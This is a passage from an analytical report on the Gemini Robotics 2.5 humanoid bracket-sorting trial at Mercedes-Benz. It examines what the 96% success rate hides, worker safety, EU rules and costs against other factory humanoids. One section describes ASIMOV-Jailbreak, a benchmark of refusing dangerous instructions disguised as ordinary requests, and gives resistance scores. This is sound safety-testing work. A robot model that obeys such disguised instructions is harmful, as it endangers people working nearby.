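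The 96% may already include retries. Parada wrote in July that the embodied reasoning (ER) model lets a robot correct itself when a step fails, so the robots in the plants could probably try again. If the companies counted every bracket that eventually reached its slot as a success, and each bracket got up to two independent attempts, the success rate for a single attempt was 80%, since both attempts would fail 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). Raising 96% to 99.84% to account for a second attempt would then count the benefit of retries twice. Publishing the first-attempt rate alongside the final rate would show whether the 96% includes retries.

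Retries also depend on the robot noticing that a pick failed. If it doesn't, it moves on to the next slot and the tray goes to an assembly worker with a wrong, extra or missing part. The table shows how many of these silent errors there would be in a 480-pick shift with an average of 19.2 failures.

| Share of failures the robot notices | Noticed per shift | Silent per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.4 | 3.8 |
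| 90% | 17.3 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 19.0 | 0.2 |

Even in the last row, the robot would make about 400 silent errors per million picks, compared with 22 reported errors per million at the company division described earlier. To match that division with a 96% success rate, the robot could miss only about one in 1,800 of its own failures, unless a barcode scan or a scale caught the ones it missed.

A lower success rate can be better for a plant if the robot notices its failures. Suppose one robot succeeds 90% of the time and notices every failure, while another succeeds 98% of the time and notices none. In 480 picks, the first has to repeat about 48, while the second sends nearly ten mistakes to the line. The repeated picks might make the first robot too slow, but a faster arm or an extra robot could solve that. To catch the second robot's mistakes, someone has to inspect every tray.

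Silent errors can also inflate the success rate itself if it comes from the ER model's log, which would count every failure the model missed as a success. Suppose the log shows 960 successes in 1,000 picks, and a person who checks the trays finds that eight of those were wrong. The true rate would be 95.2%, only 0.8 percentage points lower, but those eight errors are the ones that would have reached the assembly workers. It is unclear from the press reports whether the companies used such a log or had people inspect the trays.

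### Help that the figure might hide

宋 and 凤凰网 both write that Apollo 2 did the sorting autonomously. This probably means nobody controlled the robot remotely during the picks. People could still have helped in smaller ways, such as by separating two tangled brackets, moving a part out of a corner or restarting the software after a crash.

How the companies treated such interventions could change the result considerably. Take an invented trial of 1,000 picks in which the robot succeeds alone 864 times and fails 36 times. In the other 100 cases, a person steps in and the bracket ends up in its slot. There are at least three ways to calculate the success rate:

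| Treatment of the 100 picks with help | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 864 / 900 | 96% |
| Count them as successes | 964 / 1,000 | 96.4% |
| Count them as failures | 864 / 1,000 | 86.4% |

The first two methods both give 96% after rounding, although the robot needed help with one bracket in ten. At one pick a minute, someone would have to step in every ten minutes and could hardly work anywhere else. A robot that needed no help could also score 96%, and people could leave it alone for much longer, provided it handled its own failures.

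Some interventions have nothing to do with a failed pick. A person may bring a new bin, wipe a camera or stop the robot to let a forklift through. Human pickers need deliveries too, so a fair count would list these interventions separately from failures. It would still include the robot's requests for help, even when asking was the right decision.

### The "steep road" to fewer failures

Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, told Ars Technica in November 2026 that closing the last 4% was a "steep road". In July, after the launch of the previous model, he had called true dexterity a distant goal and said robots still learn much less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes, according to The Next Web. DeepMind has an interest in making its robots look ready for work, so his caution deserves some weight.

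Improving on a 96% success rate is hard. Reaching 99% means eliminating three out of four failures, and reaching 99.9% means eliminating 39 out of 40. The remaining failures also tend to be more varied. Engineers can fix a common problem, such as a poor grasp on one variant, by recording more demonstrations, but they may then face a dozen unrelated problems that each occur once in several thousand picks.

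Failures also become harder to collect as the robot improves. At one pick a minute and a 96% success rate, the robot fails 40 times in 1,000 picks, which takes about two shifts. At 99.9%, 40 failures would take 40,000 picks, or about 83 shifts. More robots working at once would collect failures faster, which is one reason to want a large fleet even while each robot is still unreliable.

Proving the improvement also takes longer. If a robot makes n picks without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 picks would therefore take about 3,000 picks without a failure, or just over six shifts. Showing that it makes fewer than 22 errors per million would take about 136,000, or some 284 shifts. Any failure would extend the test.

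Some recent results suggest that the remaining 4% of failures could disappear faster than Rao's remark implies. A system called RL-100 learned from human demonstrations, then improved by trial and error, partly on real robots. It completed all 1,000 test episodes across eight tasks and ran a juice stand in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. If the episodes were spread evenly, each task had only 125, so its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. Still, the result shows that learned robot controllers aren't inherently limited to a 96% success rate.

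An even closer example uses one of Google's own models, Gemini Robotics On-Device. In their work on CLIFT, Chen and colleagues turned the model's failures during use into new training examples. After two rounds, the robot performed almost perfectly on several tasks that required precise control. If the same method works for brackets, the failures at Sindelfingen and Kecskemét are useful training data. But a plant would keep finding rarer problems for months, even in a task that a laboratory could declare finished after a few dozen good attempts.

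### A strong result for a learned controller

A 96% success rate on a car plant's lines is very good for a learned controller, which gets its movements from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote for the job. The Next Web, citing The Chosun Daily, reports that in July the previous model tied a rubbish bag 44% of the time and sealed a ziplock bag 40% of the time. These figures show how unusual it is for a five-fingered robot with this kind of software to succeed more than nine times in ten, but they don't measure progress between the models, because bags are harder to handle than brackets.

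A success rate is also much better evidence than a video. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a demonstration may show the one success in 100 attempts, that its makers may have arranged the scene to avoid difficulties, and that editing can make a robot look faster and more reliable. If the companies counted attempts honestly, a 96% success rate rules out the first possibility, even without the number of attempts. The partners could still have avoided difficulties, because they chose the brackets, the bins and the place on the line.

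The model's general training makes the figure more impressive. Pickalo, a conventional bin-picking system, matched 96% in the laboratory with a simpler gripper, but its developers built it to pick rigid parts. Gemini Robotics 2.5 can also fold trousers and pick up pastries, and according to Apptronik's chief executive it needed only a few weeks of extra training for the factory. For research, this versatility and short training time matter more than another two percentage points on the bracket task.

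A plant manager has less reason to be impressed, because a robot's ability to fold trousers is no use at the station. For the model's generality to matter to the manager, it would have to reach a high success rate on many other factory jobs too, and one result from one task is weak evidence that it can.

### What a full report would contain

Outsiders could judge the trial far better with a page of additional figures. The table compares two invented trials for which a company could truthfully announce a 96% success rate.

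| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | One bracket | One ten-bracket tray |
| Result | 96 of 100 | 960 of 1,000 |
| Criterion | The robot's log shows a bracket in the slot | A scan confirms the right variant in every slot |
| Interventions | 5, left out of the count | 3, counted as failures |
| Running time at one pick a minute | 1 hour 40 minutes | 167 hours |
| Average time between interventions | 20 minutes | 56 hours |
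| Conditions | One plant, bins always full | Both plants, bins run from full to empty |
| Who counted | The developers | Inspectors from outside the partner companies |

One afternoon of results like Trial A's would be encouraging, but Trial B would be strong evidence that the robot could work with little supervision. Plant managers would still want to know what went wrong in the 40 bad trays.

The test rules need to be set before the first pick. RL-100's developers defined their protocol in advance, which prevents a team from excluding a failure after it happens. For brackets, the protocol would state which picks count, how many there will be, how many retries the robot gets and when a person may step in. Fixing the number of picks also keeps a team from stopping as soon as the success rate looks good.

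Time between failures is often more informative than a percentage, especially if the report gives the individual times and not just the average. A shift with nineteen failures would have the same 96% success rate no matter when they happened. If they were spread evenly, they would interrupt a worker every 25 minutes. If they all happened in the half hour before someone refilled a bin, the robot could work alone for the rest of the shift, and refilling the bin earlier might solve the problem.

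The report should also group the failures by type, because different types need different remedies. Useful categories would be brackets that the robot dropped and replaced, slots it left empty, wrong variants, double brackets and stops that needed a person. For each failure, the report would give the plant, the bracket variant and roughly how full the bin was. If wrong variants made up most of the 4%, better cameras or separate bins might help more than a better hand.

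An outside observer could choose 300 filled trays at random over several weeks and check them before they reached the line, instead of watching every pick. If 4% of the trays were bad, about 12 of the 300 would contain a mistake. If the observer found none, the true share of bad trays would probably be below 1%. Interventions leave no trace in a finished tray, but unedited video of a few randomly chosen shifts would show most of them.

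## Safety for people working near the robot

A robot about as heavy as a person can injure someone, while a dropped bracket only delays the plant by a few seconds. Carmakers have usually fenced robots in, but a humanoid loses much of its appeal behind a fence. People also regularly come near a picking station as they bring bins, collect trays or push carts past.

### Falls, blows, pinches and dropped parts

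The most serious hazard is probably a fall. A robot with the first Apollo's height and weight, 173 cm and 73 kg, releases about 620 joules when it topples, as much as a 10 kg box dropped from just over 6 metres. If it fell stiffly from a 5-degree lean, it would hit the floor in about 1.2 seconds, with its head moving at about 7 metres a second. If its joints gave way, it would crumple and land closer to its feet. Either way, someone crouching beside it to pick up a part would have little time to move.

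An arm can hit someone much more often than a robot falls over. A simple model treats the body as a spring and estimates the peak force of a blow as:

F = v × √(k × m)

Here v is the speed at which the arm and the person approach each other, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m combines the masses of the arm and the body. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work close to people, lists the chest's stiffness as 25 newtons per millimetre and its effective mass as 40 kg. If the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 5 kg, the combined mass is about 4.4 kg, and a blow at 1 metre a second produces a peak force of roughly 330 newtons. The limit for a brief blow to the chest is 280 newtons, so this arm would have to stay below about 0.84 metres a second. The specification gives no permissible value for a brief blow to the face, which is a problem for a robot whose shoulders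 are not far below the height of many workers' faces.

Pinched fingers are a different problem because the force lasts. The limit for clamping a hand is 140 newtons. Humanoid.Guide lists the SharpaWave's fingertip force as a little over 20 newtons, well below that limit. But the first Apollo could lift 25 kg, which takes about 245 newtons, so similar arms might trap a hand against the wall of a bin with more than the permitted force. A thin metal edge makes this worse by concentrating the force on a small area of skin.

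A dropped bracket is usually the mildest of these hazards. A half-kilogram bracket falling 1.2 metres lands with about 6 joules of energy, while the toe caps of European safety shoes must withstand 200. It could still cut a bare hand, or a person or a two-legged robot could step on it.

### Why cutting the power can cause a fall

An industrial emergency stop either cuts the power at once or brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A robot arm bolted to the floor can handle either kind, because its brakes clamp the joints when the power goes off and the floor supports its base.

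A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright because it must constantly correct its balance. If it loses power, for example when someone presses an emergency stop button, joints without brakes go limp and the robot collapses. Brakes can lock the joints, but the robot then stays up only if its weight is over its feet and nobody bumps into it. In the middle of a step it would probably topple, and the person who pressed the button may be standing right next to it.

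The robot could kneel or sit down before the power goes off, but that might take two seconds, which is a long time if an arm is pinning someone's hand. Engineers could instead cut the power to the arms immediately and leave the legs running, though the legs would then have to compensate as the arms dropped. A plant could also hang the robot from an overhead tether, which catches it if it falls but limits where it can go.

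A wide wheeled base that can stand without active balancing avoids most of the problem. If the robots at Mercedes-Benz had wheels, they may not have been able to fall this way.

SiliconANGLE reported that the previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, could adjust a robot's centre of gravity to make falls less likely. This would help when a robot leans over a deep bin, but not after the power goes off, a battery fails or the computer that controls the legs crashes. In the last two cases, the robot may not have time to kneel first.

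### Adjusting movements during the task

Gemini Robotics 2.5 includes a new safeguard called inference-time guidance. According to 智东西, it adjusts the robot's actions during work so that the robot avoids nearby physical hazards. Inference means running a model after training, so the guidance changes the movements the model produces without changing the model itself.

Researchers have several ways of doing this, which *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) lists. One is to nudge the planned movement. Suppose the plan would bring the robot's elbow within 5 cm of a colleague's shoulder, and the engineers want at least 20 cm. The software can give the plan a penalty equal to the square of the missing distance, here 15² = 225. It then works out which small change to the joint positions would reduce the penalty fastest, makes that change and repeats:

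new plan = old plan − step size × gradient of the penalty

The gradient measures how the penalty changes with each joint position. If the VLA refines a movement in several passes, the software can use the gradient to adjust it slightly at each pass. The final movement can then take the robot away from the person and still resemble the movements the model learned in training.

Another approach is to have the model generate several plans, say 16, discard those that come too close to the colleague, and choose from the rest. This is simple, but if all 16 come too close, the robot needs some other response, such as stopping. A third group of methods imposes a limit directly. For example, the software can lower the arm's maximum approach speed as it nears a person, reaching zero at the 20 cm boundary, or replace an unsafe plan with the most similar one that stays outside the boundary.

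It is often hard to decide what a robot should do when safety conflicts with finishing its task. Many methods add all the goals into one score. Suppose the score is the number of seconds a movement takes plus the number of centimetres by which it breaches the 20 cm limit on distance from people, and the robot chooses the path with the lowest score. A slow path that takes 9 seconds and stays 30 cm away scores 9. A fast path that takes 6 seconds and passes at 18 cm scores 8, so the robot takes the fast path and passes too close. A heavier penalty for breaching the limit would fix this example, but perhaps not others. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* instead puts the goals in a fixed order of priority. If distance from people comes first, no time saving can outweigh it, and the robot takes the slow path.

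The launch coverage doesn't report which method DeepMind chose or whether the guidance was running at Sindelfingen and Kecskemét, where it could have affected the success rate and speed.

### What 33% and 43% could mean

According to 智东西, the guidance raised the rate at which robots completed tasks safely by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. The article doesn't specify whether these gains are relative or in percentage points, and it gives no starting rates. The difference is large:

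| Rate without guidance | Near obstacles, +33% relative | Near obstacles, +33 points | Near people, +43% relative | Near people, +43 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 63% | 43% | 73% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% | 72% | 93% |

However, no success rate can exceed 100%, which limits how high the rates could have been before DeepMind added the guidance. Near people, the earlier rate was at most about 70% if the gain is relative (70% × 1.43 is about 100%), or 57% if the gain is in percentage points. Near obstacles, the maximums are about 75% and 67%. So if each figure compares two overall success rates, at least about 30% of attempts near people and 25% of those near obstacles did not end in safe completion without the guidance.

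The three in ten attempts that failed were not necessarily collisions. A robot that stopped at a safe distance but never finished the task would presumably count as a failure, as would one that avoided everyone but dropped the object. Plant managers would find a count of contacts and near misses far more useful than a combined score. They would also want to know whether the "people" were real, simulated or dummies.

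The gains are still encouraging, because a robot that steers around a colleague can keep working at a busy station, where having to stop for people may waste a lot of time.

### Learned safeguards and certified ones

A certified safety function has to work even when some of its parts fail. For example, a laser scanner near the floor that stops the robot when someone comes too close typically has duplicate circuits that check each other, and a fault in either one triggers a stop. Robot makers often design such functions to performance level d, an industrial reliability grade that allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can calculate the scanner's rate of dangerous failures from the failure rates of its components because it does one simple thing.

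Nobody can do the same calculation for a neural network with billions of parameters, and testing would take far too long. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in a million hours, a company would have to run one robot continuously for about 3 million hours, or 340 years, without a failure. A thousand robots would need about four months, and the test might have to start again with a new version of the model. Even the highest rate of safe completion in the table above, 93%, is far outside this range.

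Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes version 1.5, presents its safeguards as layers, each with gaps that another may cover. It says the models can detect people entering the robot's working area and stop, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

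This needn't rule out a bracket station unless the plant relies on the ER model to stop the arm. The model can track the trays as long as a separate, certified system keeps people safe.

Parada wrote in July that ER 2 was better than earlier models at detecting people nearby and could bring the robot to a safe stop if someone came too close, which she called a key requirement of collaborative safety standards. Those standards also require the stop to be reliable and fast enough, and they generally assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second. If the arm is moving towards that person at 1 metre a second, takes 0.4 seconds to brake and has a sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds, the gap between them shrinks by about 1.1 metres before the arm stops. Google describes ER 2's latency as below one second. If it were 0.9 seconds, the gap would shrink by about 3.2 metres, and the plant would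 have to add a margin for measurement errors. Picking areas are often small, so a robot with a 3.2-metre safety distance might stop whenever anyone came to fetch a tray.

It makes sense to combine learned guidance with a certified safety system. The learned guidance keeps the robot away from people, and the certified system limits its speed and force and stops it if the guidance fails. Because the robot stands on two legs, a certified stop also has to avoid making it fall.

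### Refusing dangerous instructions

A robot can also endanger people if someone tells it to do something harmful. At the November launch, DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source benchmark that measures whether a model refuses dangerous instructions disguised as ordinary requests. 凤凰网 reports that the benchmark contains hundreds of prompts across dozens of scenario types.

The best-known result from the launch is Gemini 4 Argon's 99.5% resistance, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. Argon is the general model that helped with training and simulation. As 凤凰网 points out, the 99.5% is not a score for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved Apollo 2's arms.

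凤凰网 and 智东西 both present the two scores as results on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) says DeepMind did not identify the 99.5% as a score on that benchmark. The Chinese reports are probably right, because DeepMind published the scores with the benchmark and they measure the ability it tests, but this is an inference.

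The improvement from 82% to 99.5% resistance would reduce the number of dangerous prompts a model accepts from 72 to two out of 400. If ER 2 tracked the workflow in the plants, the 82% score is the relevant one.

This is a fairly minor concern for sorting brackets, however, because the instructions come from the plant's order list and the plant can restrict who may give the robot other instructions. Apollo 2 can listen to speech, so Mercedes-Benz would also have to decide whether the robot should obey anyone who walks past.

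EconoTimes also notes that DeepMind presents the benchmark as a test of jailbreak resistance, not as a broad measure of robot safety. Any model should accept a harmless instruction such as putting a bracket in slot 2, but the movement is dangerous if a colleague's fingers are in the slot. Another DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, is a little closer to this problem. According to Parada, its measures include whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls involving the VLA.

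### The rules in December 2026

Both plants are in the European Union, so the same machinery law applies to them. Manufacturers use standards such as ISO 10218, which aren't laws themselves, to show that a machine meets the legal requirements.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2:2025, industrial robots | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1, robots that must actively balance | In development |
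| Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | In force until the new regulation replaces it |
| Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk AI in products | Not yet applicable |

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the complete installation. The 2025 edition replaced the 2011 one and incorporated much of ISO/TS 15066, including limits on contact with people. It also applies the term "collaborative" to the whole application rather than to the robot alone. This approach suits work with brackets, because even a slow robot with soft hands can cut someone if it is holding sharp metal.

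The standard's requirements suit an arm on a stable base much better than a robot that can topple. ISO 25785-1 should fill this gap by covering industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", whether on legs, wheels or something else. The working group was still drafting it in 2025, and ISO standards often take about three years to develop. Until it is finished, the maker of a two-legged robot has to find its own way to show its customer that a stop or a stumble is acceptably safe.

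The Machinery Directive, which applied during the trial, requires manufacturers to assess risks and prevent their machines from overturning or falling. Its exemption for machines built for temporary research use in laboratories doesn't extend to use in a car plant. Employers must also assess the risks of the equipment their staff work with.

The Machinery Regulation keeps this basic approach and adds rules for learning systems. Some safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" will need an assessment by an independent body. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether this rule covers a model that stops learning before it leaves the developer. The regulation also requires the control systems of such machines to keep them within a defined task and space. This could be quite restrictive for a general-purpose humanoid, since its maker would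 have to define that task and space in advance.

Someone who changes a machine after its sale in a way the manufacturer didn't plan can take on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine needs new protective measures as a result. A software update, such as a new VLA that moves the arms faster, might qualify, so Apptronik and its customers would need to agree on who may update the models and who checks them.

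Under the AI Act, AI in a machine counts as high-risk if it is a safety component, which can include a part whose failure endangers people, and if the machinery rules require an independent assessment of the machine. A robot may therefore avoid this category if it leaves its safety functions to conventional certified devices, but it is much more likely to fall into it if it relies on a learned model to stop for people. Developers of high-risk AI have to manage risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight, among other duties.

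The AI Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for its high-risk duties on AI in products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest. Debate over the proposal also covered whether the AI Act should apply to machinery directly or only through the Machinery Regulation. The duties did not apply to the trial under either date, but a company that plans to sell humanoids in Europe for years still has to prepare for them.

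### Safety arrangements at the two plants

The companies don't appear to have published the trial's risk assessment or described its fencing and supervision. A risk assessment almost certainly exists, because the law requires one and Mercedes-Benz has long experience with industrial robots. Companies rarely publish them, so the lack of a public one isn't suspicious. Google DeepMind's model card for ER 2 refers to the earlier risk analysis in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, but an analysis of a model can't replace an assessment of a particular station, with its own bins, walkways and escape routes.

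The robot could have worked in anything from a closed cell to a shared workspace. In a closed cell, a gate would stop the robot whenever someone entered, so 96% success would not show that Apollo 2 can work beside people. With a scanner and a marked zone, the robot could have worked in the open and slowed down or stopped as people approached. A shared workspace, where assembly workers took trays while the robot kept picking, would be the most impressive. A developer standing beside the robot with a hand on the stop button would make any of these arrangements safer, but the plant couldn't afford to keep one there for long.

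To judge the trial's safety, outsiders would need to know which safety arrangement the plants used, how many hours people spent within reach of the robot, and how often it stopped for them, touched them or fell. A month without an injury would be weak evidence of safety if nobody came near the robot.

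## Speed and cost compared with people and other factory humanoids

Google DeepMind and its partners haven't published how fast Apollo 2 sorted brackets or what it cost to run. Other companies have released more figures about humanoids in car plants and warehouses, which give a rough idea of how fast such robots work today. A simple calculation shows how fast a humanoid would have to be to sort brackets more cheaply than a person.

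### Figure's robots at BMW

The best-documented trial in a car plant took place at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the Californian company Figure tested its Figure 02 humanoid for 11 months. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, published in November 2025, the robot took three sheet-metal parts from racks or bins in each cycle and placed them on a welding fixture, a frame that holds parts in position while industrial robots weld them. It had to place them within 5 millimetres of the right spot, in about two seconds. Dropping a bracket into a tray slot probably takes less precision.

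Figure reports that its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours, handled more than 90,000 parts and helped build over 30,000 BMW X3 cars. The trial involved two robots, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025). At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of weekdays, so the robots probably didn't work on the line for all 11 months of the trial.

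Figure's account also gives three targets, which are easy to mistake for results:

- **Cycle time:** 84 seconds for three parts, including 37 seconds for loading.
- **Accuracy:** all three parts correctly loaded in more than 99% of cycles per shift.
- **Interventions:** none per shift.

Figure doesn't report whether the robots met any of these targets, but the totals allow a rough check of the first, an 84-second cycle. Loading 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours works out at 72 parts, or 24 cycles, an hour, so a cycle took 150 seconds on average. The target pace was about 43 cycles an hour. The robots may still have reached 84 seconds on some days, because the 1,250 hours could include slow early tests and time spent waiting for the line.

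The accuracy target is much stricter than 96%. To get all three parts right in 99% of cycles, a robot has to get each part right about 99.7% of the time. A robot that fails on 4% of its brackets fails about 12 times as often as the target allows.

The forearm broke more often than any other part of Figure's robot. It fits three joints and their electronics into a tight space where heat builds up. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model. Apollo 2 could have similar trouble with its many-jointed hands, and it would be unable to sort while waiting for repairs.

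BMW has continued with the newer Figure 03, this time in logistics. The robot has touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms, according to the car news site AutoInformed. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* describes its job as moving components from containers into trolleys, which it can then pull around the plant. This job is the closest match to Apollo 2's work at another carmaker. Ulrich Wieland, a BMW logistics vice president, told the New York Times in August 2026 that "they're still slower than humans", without saying by how much, but stressed that development was moving quickly.

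### Trials at Volvo, in China and in a warehouse

AEON, a humanoid made by the Swedish technology group Hexagon, is at an earlier stage. BMW has tried it at its Leipzig plant, and Volvo is preparing it for work in Ghent, Belgium. Guyot (2026) reports in *Après BMW et Mercedes, Volvo fait entrer des robots humanoïdes* that Volvo wants AEON to take over some repetitive and physically strenuous tasks. The robots have begun learning these tasks, and Volvo hopes to use them in production by mid-2027. Until then, AEON adds little to a comparison of speeds.

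The fastest results come from China. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial. It also cut the cycle time for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9, which is consistent with the trial's average of one task every 12.6 seconds. With no errors in that many tasks, the true failure rate under those conditions is probably below 0.13%.

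That result looks far better than 96%, but it covers a single shift, which may have been the best of many, and Nexithon Technologies doesn't say who counted. The seat-belt components may also have arrived neatly arranged, in which case the robot didn't have to do the hardest part of Apollo 2's job.

The most established warehouse deployment is at a site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. There, Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand*, 2026). GXO began with a proof of concept in late 2023 and signed a commercial agreement in June 2024. Since then Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes, a count that is more credible than most because GXO, the customer, has confirmed it.

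June 2024 to October 2026 is about 590 working days, so the site averaged about 170 totes a day. A person taking 15 seconds per tote would handle that many in under 45 minutes. Agility lists three robots at the site, though there may have been fewer at first. The robots may also spend much of the day waiting for totes to arrive.

Agility also reports about 98% accuracy "while on-task". That wording could exclude any time the robot had stopped, needed a restart or was waiting for help, so the figure has some of the same problems as the 96%.

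The table compares these deployments with the Mercedes-Benz trial. An asterisk marks figures from the robot's maker or, for Apollo 2, from DeepMind.

| Robot and site | Task | Duration | Amount handled | Cycle time | Success rate | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Mercedes-Benz | Brackets into containers | No figure | No figure | No figure | 96%* | No figure |
| Figure 02, BMW Spartanburg | Sheet metal onto a welding fixture | 11 months, 1,250+ hours* | 90,000+ parts* | Target: 84 s for three parts* | Target: over 99% of cycles* | Target: none* |
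| AEON, Volvo Ghent | Repetitive, strenuous tasks | Production planned for mid-2027 | None yet | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| G2, China | Seat-belt component | 8 hours | 2,283 tasks | 12.9 s | No errors | No figure |
| Digit, GXO Flowery Branch | Totes onto conveyors | Since 2024 | 100,000+ totes | No figure | About 98% "while on-task"* | No figure |

None of the rows gives the number of interventions. Agility's robots have run for more than 65,000 hours across all its sites, but as Nexithon Technologies points out, nobody publishes how many totes each robot handles per hour or what share of tasks need a person. Companies surely record these numbers, because a buyer can't judge the price of a robot without them.

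### How the robots compare with people

At 12.6 seconds per task, G2 would be slower than most of the human pickers Hanson and Medbo timed, but much faster than the slowest. Figure 02 averaged 50 seconds per part, but it handled larger pieces and may have had to wait for the welding robots, so comparing it with a person picking brackets is a bit unfair.

Only one report gives a speed for Apollo relative to people. According to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026), the robot reached 96% of the human baseline for efficiency in warehouse tests that included kitting. The article attributes this figure only to unnamed foreign media, and it may be a misreading of the 96% success rate at Mercedes-Benz that DeepMind had announced less than three weeks earlier, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

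A slow robot can partly compensate by working longer. At 100 picks an hour for the 22 hours a day that Apptronik advertises, it would make 2,200 picks. A person making 300 an hour, with an hour of breaks in an eight-hour shift, makes 2,100. At a plant that builds cars in one shift, the robot could sort brackets overnight for the next day, if there is space for the filled trays and the order of the cars doesn't change overnight. If the line runs around the clock, the extra hours don't help, because the robot has to supply every car as it comes.

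### What it costs to sort one bracket

The cost of sorting a bracket with a robot has two main parts, the robot's time and the time people spend fixing its failures:

cost per part = robot cost per hour / picks per hour + failure rate × cost of one repair

The following numbers are assumptions, since Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz have published none of them.

| Assumption | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
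| Cost per hour | €15 | €40 |
| Picks per hour | 100 | 300 |
| Picks that need a repair | 4% | Almost none |
| Cost of one repair | €1.33 (two minutes of a worker's time) | – |

Each bracket costs €0.20 with the robot, €0.15 for its time and about €0.05 for repairs. A person costs €40 for 300 brackets, or €0.13 each. To match that, the robot would have to make about 188 picks an hour, or one every 19 seconds, which would cut the cost of its time to €0.08 a bracket.

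At 100 picks an hour, better reliability alone wouldn't be enough, because even a robot that never failed would cost 15 cents a part. At 300 picks an hour, the robot's time would cost 5 cents a part, slightly less than the repairs, so further savings would have to come from reducing both. A plant with a slow robot should therefore improve its speed first, but a fast robot that keeps needing help loses much of its advantage.

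The result depends heavily on how fast people work. A person at Hanson and Medbo's median pace makes 500 picks an hour, at 8 cents each. To match that cost, the robot would need to make about 560 picks an hour, or one every 6.4 seconds. If the person makes more than 750 picks an hour, the robot can't match the cost at any speed, because its repairs alone cost more per pick than the person does. The fastest picker in their study worked well above that pace, though on small parts that were easy to grasp.

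Labour is much cheaper at the trial's Hungarian plant, in Kecskemét, than at its German plant, in Sindelfingen. If a worker in Kecskemét cost €15 an hour, the same as the robot, a person would sort a bracket for 5 cents. The robot would then need 500 picks an hour to break even, even though repairs would also be cheaper. The economic case for Apollo 2 is therefore much better in Sindelfingen, unless Kecskemét has trouble finding staff.

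All of this assumes there is enough work to fill the hour. A line that builds a car a minute and fits one bracket to each needs only 60 brackets an hour, however fast the picker is. Paying a person for the full hour to sort them costs €40, while the robot costs €15 plus about €3 for repairs, so the robot is much cheaper even though it is slow. But a person who can sort 300 parts an hour would normally look after several kinds of part or do other jobs in between, and the robot saves the full €40 only if it takes over all of that work.

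### Costs missing from the formula

Two minutes is a reasonable guess for a repair in which someone picks up a bracket and puts it in its slot. A wrong bracket that reaches the line can cost far more. Suppose the robot doesn't detect one in ten of its mistakes, and each of these stops the line for a minute while 50 workers wait. At €40 an hour each, a stop costs about €33. Undetected mistakes would make up 0.4% of picks and raise the robot's cost per part from €0.20 to €0.33. The added €0.13 is as much as a person costs per part in total. Most mistakes don't stop a line, so the real penalty is probably smaller, but a barcode scanner could easily pay for itself.

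The formula also leaves out the cost of preparing the robot. If a few weeks of demonstrations, training and tests cost €50,000, and the robot then makes 400,000 picks a year, preparation adds 12.5 cents a part in the first year. Spread over three years, it adds about 4 cents a part, unless a new bracket means repeating some of the preparation before then.

It is harder for a humanoid to compete with a fixed arm than with a person. Pickalo, the laboratory bin-picking system described earlier, made up to 600 picks an hour. If such an arm cost €10 an hour and needed a worker's help with 0.4% of its picks, sorting a bracket would cost about 2 cents. A factory installation would probably be slower, and people would still have to bring bins and remove packaging, but the gap is wide enough to explain some of the scepticism about humanoids. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology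 told the New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Carscoops quotes Sterling Anderson, General Motors' product chief, who finds hands useful in factories but says "it's not clear that legs are". His company is experimenting with arms and hands that don't walk.

### What robots cost to rent

According to Nexithon Technologies, a customer of Apptronik's competitor Agility has ordered 1,000 upcoming Digit 5 robots for three years at more than $300 million. That is about $100,000 per robot per year. Agility showed investors an illustrative model in which one robot brings in about $500,000 over five years, also about $100,000 a year.

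The order is an imperfect guide to the market price because the customer is a related party, with other ties to Agility, and the order depends on milestones. It also comes with warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price), which work like a discount if the customer receives them.

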